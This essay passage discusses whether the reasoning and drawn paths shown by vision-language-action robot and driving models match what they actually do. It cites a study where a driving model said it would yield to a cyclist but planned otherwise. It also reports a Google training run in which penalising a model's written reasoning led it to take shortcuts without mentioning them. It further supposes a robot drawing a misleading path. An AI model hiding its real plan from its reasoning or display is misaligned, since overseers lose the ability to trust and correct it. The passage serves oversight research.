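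A model that passed another test can still do poorly when its words are compared with its movement. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 driving scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning responded appropriately in 16.9% of cases, and its planned path did in 15.4%. Both were appropriate and matched each other in 4.6%, or about three scenes. If the reasoning and the path were unrelated, both would be appropriate about 2.6% of the time, so three scenes are little evidence of a connection. In one case, the model wrote that it would yield to a cyclist and then planned to steer without slowing down.

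The hazards were AI-generated, and none of the models had trained on such images, so Foutter and colleagues treat the scores as a rough guide. Still, a supervisor would most want the explanation to be right when the scene is unusual.

MolmoAct's path would be particularly easy to check, because software could measure how far the gripper was from the drawn path and warn Maria if the arm strayed. The warning would come after the arm had started to move, but she could use a record of past errors to judge in advance how far to trust the path.

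### When the display becomes a target

Designers may also want to use the display in training, for example by penalising the robot whenever its reasoning mentions something undesirable. A result from a language model, not a robot, suggests that this can backfire. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published by Google on 13 October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

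Anyone reading the reasoning would have thought the training was working. Google cites the episode to explain why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The same could happen with a drawn path. Suppose a manufacturer penalises a robot whenever its drawn path crosses the place where a child is standing. The robot might learn to move its arm elsewhere, as the manufacturer wants. Or it might learn to draw the path elsewhere and move as before, since the action doesn't have to follow the path. Maria's display would then be worse than if the manufacturer hadn't penalised the path, and she couldn't tell from the screen. It would be safer to penalise the arm's actual movement and leave the drawn path out of the scoring.

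Rewarding a match between the display and the action doesn't punish the robot for revealing a bad plan. Foutter and colleagues trained a driving model this way, using a critic they built called Pinocchio. It checks whether the reasoning fits the scene, whether its steps fit each other and whether the planned path fits the reasoning. Training with the critic raised the share of fully consistent cases from 27.7% to 61.4%. Training for accurate paths alone raised it to 43.4%, with slightly better driving.

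This is encouraging, but the critic learned from Gemini's judgements and Gemini also judged the results, so the model may partly have learned to produce what Gemini rates highly. More fundamentally, a matching explanation doesn't prove that the action depended on it. The researchers acknowledge that a model could be perfectly consistent and still choose its actions without using the text. Only an edit test can rule that out, and it is a better test if nobody has used it in training.

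### Giving the policy a scene graph

A learned policy could also use an explicit record that other software maintains. The usual reason is to give the policy memory. If someone puts Maria's mug in a cupboard and closes the door, the camera image no longer shows the mug, but a scene graph could still list it.

*CodeGraphVLP* (2026) combines such a graph with a planner written as code, and the planner prompts a vision-language-action model. On real-world tasks, it succeeded more often than models with other kinds of memory, and it planned faster than a system that consulted a vision-language model throughout. A familiar weakness is that the graph's attributes and relations can change with the camera's viewpoint and image quality. *Expanding Spatial and Temporal Context for Robotic Imitation Learning With Scene Graphs* (2026) feeds the graph directly into the network that generates the movements,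 aiming to handle long tasks over large areas.

These designs differ in how much Maria can see. With a planner written in code, she could in principle see both the entry for her mug and the step that uses it. She couldn't see how the network turns that step and the camera image into a movement, including how it selects which mug to grip. When the graph goes straight into the network, she can read the graph but can't tell how much the network uses it. The edit test would work here too. She could change "vase" to "mug" in the graph and see whether the arm goes somewhere else.

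The graph could also serve as a check on the policy. If the goal is O2, the blue mug, and MolmoAct's path ends at O3, the white one, the robot could stop and ask. Nobody seems to have tested this combination. It would catch some wrong reaches, but it would also rely on any mistakes in the graph. If the graph listed the white mug as Maria's, the check would stop an arm that was correctly heading for the blue one. Maria would at least have a reason to look at the screen, where she could see that the graph listed the white mug as hers while the path led to the blue one.
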